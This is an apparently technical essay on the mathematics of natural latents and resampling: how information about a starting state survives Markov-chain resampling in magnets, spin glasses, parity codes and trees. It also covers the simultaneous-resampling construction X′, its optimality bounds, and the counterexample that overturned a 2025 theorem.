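A magnet below its critical temperature is a better case. On a large square grid, little about the starting state soon matters except the sign of its magnetization, long before information could cross the grid. Spins much further apart than 2T are still strongly correlated, and the sign accounts for nearly all of this correlation, so a small approximate summary is useful here.

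Wentworth suggested two ways to find such summaries. The first is to split the effect of resampling into patterns that decay at different rates and keep those that decay slowly. This works well for correlations, but information measures involve logarithms of probabilities, and these logarithms become very large and negative when a probability is close to zero. Splitting up the logarithms instead makes it harder to follow the process over many rounds.

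The second is to divide the system into large regions separated by corridors 2T wide. Given Λ, the regions are independent, so the logarithm of their joint probability is a sum with one term per region. With T = 10 on a square grid, regions 2,000 spins wide would cover 98% of the spins. The next step is to treat this sum as if it described the whole system, which Wentworth called "extremely sketchy". The sum leaves out the spins in the corridors, through which neighbouring regions interact.

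Another commenter objected that the theorem groups parts by raw distance, so one can draw the regions almost anywhere. Wentworth expected different choices to give approximately the same Λ when T is large enough, but had no proof. Distance doesn't help with the genomes or the die, because all the parts in those examples are neighbours.

#### Independence without redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat mediation and redundancy as separate requirements on a *latent*, an additional variable defined by its probabilities given the observed parts. A latent satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent of one another once we know the latent, and *redundancy* if we can still recover it from the remaining parts after losing some of them.

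Mediation alone is easy to achieve. A complete list of the parts' values satisfies it, because no part can add information to the list. The starting state in the Lightcone Theorem satisfies a weaker form of mediation, for distant parts only, and it generally fails the redundancy requirement. In the line of stations, the state after one round leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about each original odd value. It still contains the even values, but each is stored at only one station, so deleting that station also leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its value.

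## Does long survival always mean redundant encoding?

In practice, people who use resampling see information about the starting state last for a long but finite number of sweeps. They have to infer from this that many parts encode the information, and they then treat it as a candidate abstraction. In several well-studied systems, this inference is less reliable or fails.

### Slow mixing without memory

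A *spin glass* is a system of ±1 spins in which some interactions favour agreement and others favour disagreement, in a fixed random pattern. No arrangement satisfies every interaction, and the most probable arrangements can lie far apart, with improbable ones in between. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair of the N spins interacts. Physicists had predicted from simulations and informal arguments that the model's mixing time at low temperatures grows roughly as e^(N^(1/3)). *Exponentially Slow Mixing of the Low Temperature SK Model* (2025) proves that it is exponential in N itself. *Lower bound on the mixing time of p-spin glasses* (2026) proves exponentially slow mixing for glasses in which groups of p spins interact, if p is large and the temperature low enough.

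Neither theorem implies that a typical starting state leaves a lasting trace. *Sequential Dynamics in Ising Spin Glasses* (2025) points out that proofs of this kind establish only that some bad starting states exist, and these may be too rare under P to matter for I(X⁰; Xᵗ). Montanari and Semerjian's *Rigorous Inequalities between Length and Time Scales in Glassy Systems* describes such a case for a p-spin glass on a sparse random network. Over a range of temperatures, the spectral gap is exponentially small, but a chain started from P forgets each spin's original value within a number of sweeps that does not depend on N. A long mixing time is therefore only weak evidence of redundant information.

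At lower temperatures, typical starting states do leave a trace, but it need not have a short description. *Shattering in Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2023) studies a glass whose state is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. For large p and certain temperatures, the distribution splits into small, well-separated clusters. Each cluster has an exponentially small probability, but together they contain nearly all the probability. A process that starts from a state drawn from P and makes small random moves stays correlated with its starting point for an exponentially long time.

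The process in effect preserves which cluster it began in. If no cluster has a probability above e^(−cN), it takes at least 1.44cN bits to name one, so the description grows in proportion to the system's size. A magnet below its critical temperature, by contrast, preserves one bit, however large it is.

### What a long memory guarantees

Montanari and Semerjian also proved that a long memory does require some information to be stored elsewhere. Their theorem covers systems whose parts have finitely many values and a limited number of neighbours, and in which each part has some value that is always possible. It relates two quantities for a given part i:

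- τ is the time, in sweeps, until the part's correlation with its own original value falls below a small threshold.
- ℓ is the distance beyond which all the remaining parts, even taken together, are nearly useless for predicting part i.

Apart from small differences in the thresholds, the theorem is

C₁ℓ ≤ τ ≤ 1 + A·e^(C₂V),

where V is the number of parts within distance ℓ of part i, and C₁, C₂ and A are constants.

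The upper bound comes from treating the parts within distance ℓ as a small system with changing surroundings. In any short period, there is some chance that every part of this system takes its always-possible value, which erases the old state. The wait for this is at most exponential in V. After that, only the surroundings could still hold information about part i, and by the definition of ℓ they never held much. If information about a part survives longer, the part must therefore be predictable from further away.

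For the lower bound, suppose the distant surroundings were frozen. They would keep part i correlated with its original value forever. In the real process they do change, but the effects of those changes spread only a limited distance per sweep, as in the Lightcone Theorem, so for a time of order ℓ, part i behaves as if the surroundings were frozen.

This guarantee applies only to the distant region as a whole. One pencil is enough to learn what other pencils contain, but predicting one part of a glass may take nearly all of the others. Physicists were long puzzled that glasses become extremely sluggish while correlations between pairs of points look almost the same as in a liquid. Montanari and Semerjian's explanation is that the growing distance appears only in correlations between one point and a whole region.

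The time can also grow much faster than the distance. In simulations of a million spins, each belonging to three groups of three, both diverged as the temperature approached about 0.51. When the temperature gets 100 times closer to that value, the distance becomes about ten times as long and the time about 2.5 million times as long.

### Messages that no small region reveals

In the three-bit parity system, information survived only because of a rule that involved all the parts. Information can survive in the same way in large systems whose rules each involve only a few bits. A *low-density parity-check code* has n bits and a list of checks, each requiring a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Its *codewords* are the states that satisfy every check.

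Hong, Guo and Lucas (2024), in *Quantum memory at nonzero temperature in a thermodynamically trivial system*, studied random codes of this type. If each bit belongs to three checks and each check contains six bits, a million bits can hold a message of 500,000 bits. Instead of forbidding errors, they made a state less probable by a factor of e^(−2β) for each violated check. They then started from a codeword and changed one bit at a time, using a rule that preserves P. The message lasts for an exponentially long time at low temperatures, for the following reason:

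1. Flipping any set of up to γn bits in a codeword violates at least η times as many checks as there are flipped bits, where γ and η are constants of the code.
2. To reach another codeword, the chain has to pass through states with γn/2 flipped bits. Each of these is at most e^(−βηγn) times as probable as the codeword.
3. The number of such states is also exponential in n, but at low temperatures the penalty outweighs it, as in Peierls's argument for magnets.
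4. Until the chain reaches one of them, the state is closer to the original codeword than to any other, so a decoder can in principle recover the message.

The bits nevertheless reveal very little about one another. In these codes no check follows from the others, so each is violated independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), and all states that violate the same checks are equally probable. The parity of a group of bits is therefore equally likely to be even or odd unless some combination of checks fixes it. A few widely separated bits contain no such group, so they are independent. Reading a small region reveals the bits in it and almost nothing about the rest of the message.

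Redrawing several parts together removed the parity bits in the three-bit system, but it does not solve the problem for these large codes, because any two codewords differ in at least a fixed fraction of their n bits. If errors are impossible, the whole message survives even when each step redraws any block containing less than that fraction of the bits. Redrawing blocks large enough to erase the message would also erase quantities with thousands of copies, which people might well want to keep.

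A codeword is an unusual starting state. At β = 4, a state drawn from P violates about 168 of the 500,000 checks, while a state in the valley around a codeword typically violates none. Hong and colleagues describe the rest of the landscape as a "swamp" of deep valleys, most of which contain no codeword. *Expansion creates spin-glass order in finite-connectivity models* (2025) proves that in suitable codes P divides into pieces that each have exponentially small probability, and that there are exponentially more pieces than codewords.

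Information about typical starting states can also survive for a long time in such systems. The p-spin glass on a sparse network is a system of parity checks, each randomly set to require odd or even parity. Montanari and Semerjian proved that with three spins per check and three checks per spin, a fixed fraction of the spins stay correlated with their original values for an exponentially long time at any temperature between zero and 0.47. Their result holds for starting states drawn from P.

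### Stripes and chosen starting states

How much information survives in a magnet depends strongly on the distribution the starting state is drawn from. *Information Storage in the Stochastic Ising Model* studies the largest I(X⁰; Xᵗ) that any starting distribution can achieve, which is the amount of data someone could store in a square grid of n spins until time t by setting the spins freely.

At zero temperature, a redrawn spin takes the majority value of its neighbours, or a value chosen by a fair coin flip if they are tied. Horizontal or vertical stripes at least two spins wide never change, because every spin agrees with most of its neighbours. No other patterns are completely stable. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid can therefore store about 694 bits forever, the base-2 logarithm of the number of striped patterns.

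Square droplets can store more, but only for a limited time. The spins at a droplet's corners have two neighbours of each sign, so they can flip, and the droplet wears away from the corners. A droplet with sides of length ℓ lasts on the order of ℓ² sweeps, and a grid of n spins has room for about n/ℓ² droplets. A grid of a million spins can therefore store roughly 10,000 bits for about 100 sweeps, or 100 bits for about 10,000 sweeps.

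At low but nonzero temperature, a number of bits proportional to the side length of the grid remains readable for at least e^(cβ) sweeps, for any constant c < 1. This lower bound depends on the temperature and does not grow with the grid. By comparison, a starting configuration drawn from P retains only about one bit in the long run.

In a honeycomb network at zero temperature, information can survive for ever without being widely distributed if the starting state is chosen suitably. Each redrawn spin takes the majority value of its neighbours, and spins away from the border have three neighbours, so they never face a tie. A ring of six matching spins keeps its value for ever because each spin agrees with two of its three neighbours. The network can therefore store a number of bits proportional to its size, with each bit confined to a few neighbouring spins.

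Wentworth's definition avoids these cases by requiring X⁰ to come from P, but the result then depends on having the right P. A hard disk is full of magnetic patterns that somebody chose, and these would be practically impossible under a model of the disk as a magnet in equilibrium.

### Moves that flip whole regions

Survival also depends on how the process changes the state. The *Swendsen–Wang* algorithm preserves the distribution of the Ising model but changes many spins at once:

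1. Link each pair of neighbouring spins that agree, with probability 1 − e^(−2β).
2. Treat every group of linked spins as a cluster, and give each cluster a new sign by flipping a fair coin.

Below the critical temperature, one cluster covers most of the grid, with about 91% of the spins on average at β = 0.5. Its coin flip determines the new sign of the total magnetisation regardless of the old sign, so a single update erases nearly all of the one bit that single-site resampling would keep for an exponentially long time. *Rapid mixing of Swendsen-Wang and single-bond dynamics in two dimensions* (2012) proves that the algorithm mixes rapidly on the square grid, and *Swendsen-Wang dynamics for the ferromagnetic Ising model with external fields* (2022) gives related results for networks of other shapes.

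The sign is just as redundant as before, because any large patch of the grid shows the new sign after each update. Redundancy depends only on P, but survival also depends on the choice of moves. In the extreme case, redrawing the whole state from P also preserves P, but it erases all information about the previous state in one step.

A defender of the resampling argument can reply that the laws of our world are local. Wentworth claimed his result only for worlds with local laws, "like ours". Heat disturbs the atoms of a magnet a few at a time, and no physical process makes most of them reverse together at random. Hong and colleagues note that magnetic storage relies on this, because the surroundings correct small errors before they build up.

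Local moves are useful because they test whether information has copies elsewhere. If a step redraws one small patch and the information remains, something outside the patch must have held it. A cluster update changes nearly all the copies together, so losing the sign does not show how many copies there were. Physical locality alone cannot justify using local moves, because resampling steps are operations on a model and do not represent the passage of time.

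Locality would also exclude many of the codes. Hong and colleagues point out that a typical low-density parity-check code cannot fit into any finite number of dimensions with the bits of each check close together. But a code can have a long memory without the strongest form of protection. *Diffusion Codes* (2025), which studies codes with an adjustable amount of non-locality, uses a theorem that requires the number of violated checks to keep rising only until the number of errors reaches some size δ(n). If δ(n) grows faster than log n, the memory time at low temperatures grows exponentially in δ(n). Locality in the physical world therefore makes the parity codes less worrying but does not prove that every long-lived quantity is easy to read.

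### Trees, where the link is tight

In the Ising model on a tree, information starts to survive resampling for a long time at exactly the same noise level at which it becomes readable from far away. Suppose the root of a binary tree holds a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each child copies its parent with error probability ε. In *Glauber Dynamics on Trees and Hyperbolic Graphs*, Berger, Kenyon and colleagues compared how much the leaves reveal about the root with how long the most persistent correlation survives resampling.

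| Error probability | Information about the root in very distant leaves | Relaxation time, in sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14.6% | Tends to zero | Stays bounded as the tree grows |
| Below 14.6% | Stays above a positive amount | Grows at least as a power of the tree's size |

The sum of the leaf values, counted as +1 and −1, explains why the two thresholds coincide. Let θ = 1 − 2ε, and suppose the tree has r generations and therefore 2^r leaves.

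1. If the root is +1, the expected sum is (2θ)^r. Independent leaves would have random variation of about 2^(r/2).
2. The square of the ratio between these is (2θ²)^r. If 2θ² is below 1, the variation swamps the signal from the root in a deep tree. If 2θ² is above 1, shared ancestors increase the variation too, but only to about the same size as the signal, so the sum remains informative.
3. One sweep redraws each leaf about once and changes the sum by about 2^(r/2). When 2θ² is above 1, the sum is typically about (2θ)^r in size, so a random walk needs on the order of (2θ²)^r sweeps to cover its range.

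An error probability of 14.6% gives 2θ² = 1. With 10% errors and 20 generations, (2θ²)^r is about 139. With 20% errors, 2θ² is 0.72, so both the leaves' information about the root and the long survival disappear as the tree grows.

Typical states also behave differently from chosen ones when the error probability is between 14.6% and 25%. Setting every leaf to +1 would still influence the root, however deep the tree, but leaves drawn from P very rarely look like that. Typical leaves reveal almost nothing about the root, and the chain mixes quickly.

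Berger and colleagues proved one direction of the connection for general networks. If each part has a limited number of neighbours and the relaxation time stays bounded as the network grows, the information that distant parts contain about any fixed small group falls exponentially with distance. Resampling must therefore be slow when information can be read from far away. The converse is less firmly established, even on trees. *Phase Transition for Glauber Dynamics for Independent Sets on Regular Trees* (2010) studies random sets of sites in which no two are neighbours. It proves a slowdown at the corresponding threshold, but only for a specially constructed condition on the leaves.

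On a tree, the memory also lasts for a much shorter time than in a magnet on a grid. Berger and colleagues bound the relaxation time of any Ising model in which neighbours tend to align by

n·e^((4ξ+2Δ)β),

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any site has. The *cut-width* ξ measures how narrow the network is. To find it, add the sites one by one in the best possible order, and record the largest number of links that ever run between sites already added and those still to come. For a binary tree, ξ grows only as the logarithm of n, so the bound is a power of n. For a square grid, ξ is about the length of a side, which allows the exponential times seen below the critical temperature.

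### Fast mixing within a phase, slow mixing between phases

The examples suggest a more precise assumption than slow mixing. Let F be the redundant quantity in the starting state, such as the sign of the magnetisation. Since X⁰ determines F, the surviving information splits exactly into two parts:

I(X⁰; Xᵗ) = I(F; Xᵗ) + I(X⁰; Xᵗ | F).

The argument needs two times, t₁ and a much later t₂. By t₁, resampling must have erased all information about X⁰ except F, so that I(X⁰; Xᵗ | F) is close to zero. Until t₂, F must still be readable from Xᵗ, so that I(F; Xᵗ) is close to H(F), the entropy of F. Between these times, the surviving information is very nearly H(F) and consists of F alone. The chain must therefore mix quickly among states with the same F and slowly between different values of F.

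Recent work proves this pattern for several models. In *Rapid phase ordering of Ising dynamics on ℤ²*, Gheissari and Sly (2026) start a magnet on an n × n grid with independent spins, each plus with a sufficiently high probability. At any temperature below the critical one, the state becomes almost indistinguishable from the plus phase within n^(o(1)) sweeps, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and stays that way for a time exponential in n. The start has to be random because wide strips of minus spins can trap the chain. For magnets on sparse random networks, *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs* (2026) proves a similar separation of timescales that covers every start with a large enough majority.

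Those proofs rely on all the interactions favouring agreement. *Rapid mixing within a phase for Ising models* (Paliy and Sohn, 2026) also allows interactions that favour disagreement. One of its applications is recovering a hidden list of n signs from noisy comparisons of every pair. The comparisons cannot distinguish the list from the same list with every sign flipped, so the distribution over possible answers has two phases. If the signal is strong enough, resampling from a rough initial guess settles into one phase after on the order of n log n steps and stays there for an exponentially long time.

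A system can also have more than two phases. In the Curie–Weiss–Potts model, each spin has one of q values and interacts equally with all the others, and at low temperatures one value dominates. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model*, showed that the mixing time is the typical time to switch phases multiplied by the mixing time of a small Markov chain whose states are the phases. With three equally probable phases, the identity of the dominant value accounts for 1.58 bits.

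These two timescales do not guarantee that F is easy to read. *Rapid mixing for Gibbs states within a logical sector* (2025) proves that certain quantum memories mix fast within a fixed encoded message, although mixing between messages is slow. F is the message in that case, and in a glass it might be the label of a cluster. One therefore has to check separately how much of the system is needed to recover F. In the ordered phase of a magnet, according to *Diverging conditional correlation lengths in the approach to high temperature* (2025), a modest patch reveals almost as much about a distant region as a large one does. Such a phase is a repetition code, which stores the same bit many times. A parity code can keep its message for just as long, but a small patch is not enough to read it.

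## Can a single round of resampling compute the abstraction?

Even when a long run of resampling isolates a redundant quantity, it outputs a full state of the system rather than the quantity itself. Someone still has to choose when to stop and work out what the first and last states have in common. In 2022 Wentworth hoped that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem would reduce this to finding a modest number of features, but that approach requires a small summary to exist, and nobody has proved that one does.

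A 2024 method avoids the long run of repeated resampling by redrawing every part once, at the same time. It also includes a way to score the result.

### Natural latents

The score depends on Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 definition of a natural latent. A latent Λ is natural if it approximately satisfies both mediation and redundancy, and the error in each is a KL divergence.

For mediation, the error is

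ε_med = KL( P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] ⋯ P[X_n | Λ] ).

With two parts, this equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information they still share when we know the latent.

Redundancy comes in two strengths. For any-one redundancy, the error for part i is I(Λ; X_rest | X_i), the information about Λ that all the other parts add to X_i. We write ε_red for the largest of these errors. For all-but-one redundancy, the error for part i is I(Λ; X_i | X_rest), the information about Λ that we lose by removing part i.

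*Calculating natural latents via resampling* illustrates any-one redundancy with a bucket of water at an even temperature. A thermometer gives the same reading wherever we put it, and once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in another.

The bias of a die satisfies mediation but has only all-but-one redundancy, because 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as 1,000, but a single roll does not. If all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, removing one of 1,000 flips loses about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias.

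The exact number of heads would be a poor latent, even though it looks like a good estimate of the bias. The total and 999 of the flips determine the missing flip, so the all-but-one error is 0.72 bits. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take the latent to be a bias drawn at random from the values that are plausible given the flips. The slight randomness obscures the last digits of the count, which would otherwise reveal individual flips.

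Some systems have no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a biased coin, which are too few to identify the bias that connects them. A reader imagined three boxes of doughnuts with the same ratio of big to small, where only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. A latent that omits the flavour ratio fails mediation, and one that includes it fails redundancy because it can't be inferred from box 3. Another reader suggested treating size and flavour as separate variables, so that size has its own natural latent.

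### Redrawing every part at once

The construction takes a state X and draws a new value X′_i for each part from P[X_i | X_rest], always using the original values of the other parts. Together the new values form X′, and X′ itself is the latent:

P[X′ = x′ | X = x] = ∏ P[X_i = x′_i | X_rest = x_rest].

In an ordinary sweep, each redraw uses the new values of the parts already redrawn. Here, no new value affects any other.

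The post's example has three batches of 500 rolls of the same die. We redraw the first batch by drawing a plausible bias given the 1,000 rolls in the other two batches, then simulating 500 rolls with that bias. We do the same for the other batches, drawing a fresh bias each time. The new rolls reflect the bias of the die but not the order or outcome of particular original rolls. More generally, if each part consists of a shared quantity plus its own independent noise, redrawing the part keeps the quantity and replaces the noise.

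#### For X′, redundancy implies mediation

Latents usually have to pass both tests separately. X′ only has to pass the test for any-one redundancy, for the following reason:

1. The new value X′_i comes from the correct conditional distribution, so X′_i and X_rest have the same joint distribution as X_i and X_rest. Hence H(X_rest | X_i) = H(X_rest | X′_i).
2. The redundancy error for part i is H(X_rest | X_i) − H(X_rest | X_i, X′). By step 1, we can replace the first term with H(X_rest | X′_i).
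3. The whole of X′ leaves no more uncertainty than X′_i alone. The error is therefore at least H(X_rest | X′) − H(X_rest | X_i, X′), which equals I(X_i; X_rest | X′).

That last quantity is the information that part i still shares with the rest once we know X′. If the redundancy error is small for every part, X′ must account for nearly everything the parts share. The total mediation error is at most n − 1 times the largest redundancy error.

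#### If a good latent exists, X′ is nearly as good

Suppose that some latent Λ over three parts has errors ε_med and ε_red. The proof shows that the redundancy error of X′ cannot be much larger:

1. Each part nearly accounts for what the other two share. Parts 2 and 3 share information mainly through Λ, and part 1 already reveals most of Λ. In symbols, I(X₂; X₃ | X₁) ≤ ε_med + ε_red, and likewise for the other combinations.
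2. X′ has approximate all-but-one redundancy. If we lose X₂, for example, we can still predict X′ nearly as well. The new value X′₂ never depended on X₂, and for X′₁ and X′₃ the remaining parts are nearly adequate substitutes.
3. Λ accounts for nearly all the information that X′ contains about X. By step 2, X′ reflects only what several parts reveal together, and by mediation the parts share little beyond Λ.
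4. Any single part reveals nearly all of Λ, so it also reveals nearly everything that X reveals about X′. This is any-one redundancy.

The resulting bound is

redundancy error of X′ ≤ 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The post calls this *competitive optimality*, meaning that X′ may not be the best latent but is worse than the best by at most a limited factor. The post's proof does not cover two-part systems, because step 1 requires a third part.

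The post describes the numbers 9 and 7 as unaesthetic and invites improvements. We can reduce both to 5 by adding up the information in each new value directly. For part 1, this gives

I(X′; X₂, X₃ | X₁) ≤ 3·I(X₂; X₃ | X₁) + I(X₁; X₂ | X₃) + I(X₁; X₃ | X₂).

The new values of parts 2 and 3 each contribute one of the three copies of I(X₂; X₃ | X₁), and the new value of part 1 contributes the rest. By step 1, each of the five terms is at most ε_med + ε_red.

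The factors in the bound must grow with the number of parts. Suppose 24 bits are random except that the number of ones must be even. Any 23 of them determine the last, so X′ = X. A constant has a redundancy error of zero and a mediation error of one bit, so the bound with factors 9 and 7 would limit the error of X′ to 9 bits. But the any-one redundancy error of X′ is 22 bits. The direct count gives a bound of (n + 2)(ε_med + ε_red) for n parts, which is 26 bits here.

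#### Do later corrections affect the proof?

The original proof represents each condition as a graph and combines the graphs using rules from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, which track the approximation errors. A later theorem by the same researchers, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, turned out to be false. That theorem was about redrawing the latent instead of the parts, and its proof replaced KL divergences with a second-order approximation that does not always hold. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy say they found the flaw after about 20 hours of work on the proof.

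The 2024 argument uses no such approximation. The direct count for three parts relies only on standard entropy inequalities, so the result for X′ holds whether or not the later theorem can be repaired.

### What a bad score rules out

If X′ has a low redundancy error, it is an approximate natural latent. A high error sets a minimum on the errors of every other latent. For example, with three parts and a redundancy error of one bit, no latent can have ε_med + ε_red below 0.2 bits.

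Step 1 gives an even simpler test that doesn't require X′. Whenever two groups of parts still share a lot of information given a third group, every latent must have large errors. The three weather stations fail this test because stations 1 and 2 share 0.21 bits even when we know station 3. The three-bit parity system also fails, since any two of its bits share a full bit of information given the third. Under all-but-one redundancy, however, the parity system's entire state is an exact natural latent.

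The die also does poorly on this test, even if we group its rolls into a few large batches. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls the bias a natural latent of two batches of 1,000 rolls "to reasonable precision". But the errors, measured in bits, do not shrink to zero as the batches grow. Three batches always give a more precise estimate of the bias than one, and given the first batch, the other two still share some of this extra information. For three large, equal batches of coin flips, the shared amount approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.21 bits. A six-sided die has five independent probabilities, so its shared amount approaches five times that, or 1.04 bits. No latent can have a combined error smaller than the shared amount, regardless of the number of rolls.

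A quantity with only a few possible values does not have this problem. Suppose a system consists of three batches, each with 100 copies of the same bit, and each copy is wrong with probability 10%. Any one batch determines the bit almost perfectly. The redundancy error of the bit is below 10⁻²⁰ bits, and X′ must be almost as good.

### A test with 24 measurements

*Calculating natural latents via resampling* includes one numerical check. An unknown quantity θ has a standard normal distribution, and there are 24 independent measurements of it, X_i = θ + αZ_i, where each Z_i is standard normal noise and α = 0.5. The paper calculates X′ from the joint distribution of the measurements alone, without using θ.

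| Error, in bits | Known latent θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Any-one redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| All-but-one redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ satisfies every condition about as well as θ, so the method recovers a latent of the same quality without needing it specified in advance. The measurements contain 3.30 bits of information about θ and 3.29 bits about X′.

But neither latent has good any-one redundancy. A single measurement contains only 1.16 bits about θ, and the error is the other 2.14 bits, which come from the remaining measurements. The error grows slightly as the measurements become more accurate, approaching ½ log₂ 24, or 2.29 bits, as α goes to zero. Grouping the measurements into three sets of eight would reduce it to 0.78 bits.

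The post correctly concludes from its theorems that no latent for this system has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits, but the three-part proof doesn't justify this for 24 parts, as the parity example shows. Given any one measurement, the other 23, split into groups of 11 and 12, still share 1.21 bits. Every latent therefore has a combined error of at least 1.21 bits, which is a stronger limit than the post's.

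The test confirms that the calculation works in a simple case, but it is weak evidence of how well the method performs in general. Its variables are all normally distributed and its measurements are interchangeable. Since θ has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits, even the published bound permits an error of about 15 bits for X′, so the result could hardly have violated it. The system also has no good any-one latent for X′ to recover.

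### One round or a long run?

If every part determines a quantity exactly, both methods preserve it, because each new value must agree with the others. The methods differ when the redundancy is weaker.

The example of the three smoke alarms shows that a simultaneous round can lose information that ordinary resampling keeps forever. When all three alarms are sounding, any one of them could be silent, since two are enough to indicate smoke. If we redraw all three at once, each falls silent with probability one half, so all three fall silent with probability one eighth. Overall, X′ leaves 0.10 bits of uncertainty about whether there was smoke.

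The same independence means that X′ is generally not a typical state of the system. If a coin and a record agree 90% of the time, the new coin and record agree only 75.6% of the time. Repeating simultaneous rounds would therefore not preserve P, whereas ordinary resampling does.

A single round can also keep too much. In a long line of weather stations, each new report reflects its two neighbours, so X′ contains information about every stretch of the line. A long run would erase these local details. X′ would score poorly, though, because no single station's report gives much information about distant stations. The score also detects the pair of identical bits in a thousand-part system. Both methods preserve the shared bit, but a long run has no built-in check to show that the other 998 parts contain no information about it. X′ has a redundancy error of one bit for each of those parts.

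If the parts are large, one round of resampling can be enough. For example, if we redraw each of three big, widely separated patches of a magnet below its critical temperature given the other two, the new patches have the old sign of magnetisation but new details. X′ therefore isolates the sign, and we don't need to choose a stopping time. But drawing a whole patch from its conditional distribution is hard, and may itself require a long run of single-spin resampling.

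X′ is also as large as the original state. For the three batches of die rolls, it is a list of 1,500 new rolls, from which someone still has to extract the bias. Because X′ includes fresh randomness, it generally fails the stricter redundancy condition in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper. That condition requires each part to determine the latent almost completely, so that H(Λ | X_i) is small.

Two conjectures from 2023 would have made the method more widely useful. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that X′ is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists, even with only all-but-one redundancy. Wentworth later said that the 2024 proof settles this for any-one redundancy with at least three parts, but that the other case is open. They also hoped that the joint distribution of X and X′ would have an exponential form,

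P[X, X′] = (1/Z) · exp( Σ φ_ij(X_i, X′_j) ),

where each φ_ij depends on one old part and one new part, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This would have revived the idea of a simple description through the exponential family. But the argument relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem and meets the same obstacle as the 2022 factorisation proof, because an exact any-one natural latent that carries information requires some combinations to be impossible.

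The answer also depends on having an accurate P. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by counterexample that two distributions with a small KL divergence between them need not have natural latents with nearly the same information.

In the comments on *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, a reader asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's language model. Wentworth expected that people would usually find a candidate signal by other means and then check whether it satisfies the two conditions. He had earlier thought the central use of X′ was to calculate latents, but he now saw it mainly as a way to rule out better ones, for example when designing a toy environment for training a system. He added that it was still an open question whether the checks on a candidate would be statistical tests on data or an analysis of the model's workings.

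## Does approximate redundancy survive repeated resampling?

Exact redundancy survives any number of redraws, but most redundancy is only approximate. If each part determines a latent almost completely, every redraw can lose a little information about the latent. How long that information lasts depends on how these losses build up.

Suppose that in a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ has redundancy errors ε₁ = I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and ε₂ = I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), both at most ε.

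1. We redraw X₁ given X₂. The new X₁ contains nothing about Λ that X₂ does not, so the state loses exactly ε₂, which is at most ε.
2. We redraw X₂ given the new X₁. The loss is now the information about Λ that the old X₂ added to the *new* X₁. The assumption about ε₁ does not bound this loss directly, because it is about the original X₁.

We get the same joint distribution if we redraw the latent instead of the parts, sampling Λ′ from P[Λ | X₂]. The loss in step 2 is therefore I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁), the redundancy error of the redrawn latent.

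### The theorem of August 2025

On 21 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that this error is at most 9ε. Their argument had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a latent that equals Λ with a small probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it seems enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
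2. When two distributions are nearly equal, the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is about twice the squared *Hellinger distance*. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of their probabilities.
3. Unlike KL divergence, this distance obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps of length at most √(ε/2) lead from the distribution of Λ′ given both parts to its distribution given X₁ alone. The total is 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling it gives 9ε.

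In their numerical searches, the new error was at most about four times ε₁ + ε₂, which would allow up to 8ε if both equal ε. But in the cases that reached this ratio, one of the original errors was five to ten times the other, so they hoped to reduce the factor from 9 to about 4.

About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the approximation in step 2 fails. It requires the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be close to 1, but step 1 only makes the probabilities small. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities zp and zq, both go to zero as z shrinks, but their ratio remains p/q, so the terms the approximation leaves out are as important as before.

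Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample with a ratio above 10. Gillen was at first convinced that it was a numerical error. Wentworth and Lorell had dismissed similar cases, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, for the same reason. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened the counterexample until the ratio had no upper limit. One version used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, which explains why ordinary numerical searches had missed the problem. Wentworth and Lorell now thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

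### Why rare events break the bound

In a simpler counterexample, two detectors look for a very rare particle in each of 10¹⁵ time slots. Detector 2 fires in each slot with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so it fires about once in total. Detector 1 fires in 90% of the slots where detector 2 fires, and in no others. Each detector's complete record is one part of the system, and Λ is a copy of detector 1's original record.

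Λ is a good latent by the usual tests. X₁ determines it exactly, so ε₁ = 0, and the mediation error is also zero. The only error is ε₂ = 0.47 bits, because detector 2's record doesn't show whether detector 1 missed the particle. The original state contains 46.3 bits about Λ, mostly about when detector 1 fired.

Redrawing detector 1's record loses 0.47 bits. The new record has a 10% chance of missing any particle that detector 2 recorded. If it misses one, redrawing detector 2's record almost certainly erases the particle there too, because when detector 1 records nothing, there was almost always no particle. Both records have then lost the particle's arrival time, which is about 50 bits of information. On average, this second redraw loses 4.9 bits, more than ten times ε.

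If the particles are a thousand times rarer and there are a thousand times as many slots, the first loss stays the same and the second grows by 0.9 bits. The second loss can therefore grow without limit, so no bound that depends only on ε can hold. The counterexample still works under the 2025 theorem's assumption that every combination of values is possible, because we can give the impossible combinations probabilities so small that the losses hardly change.

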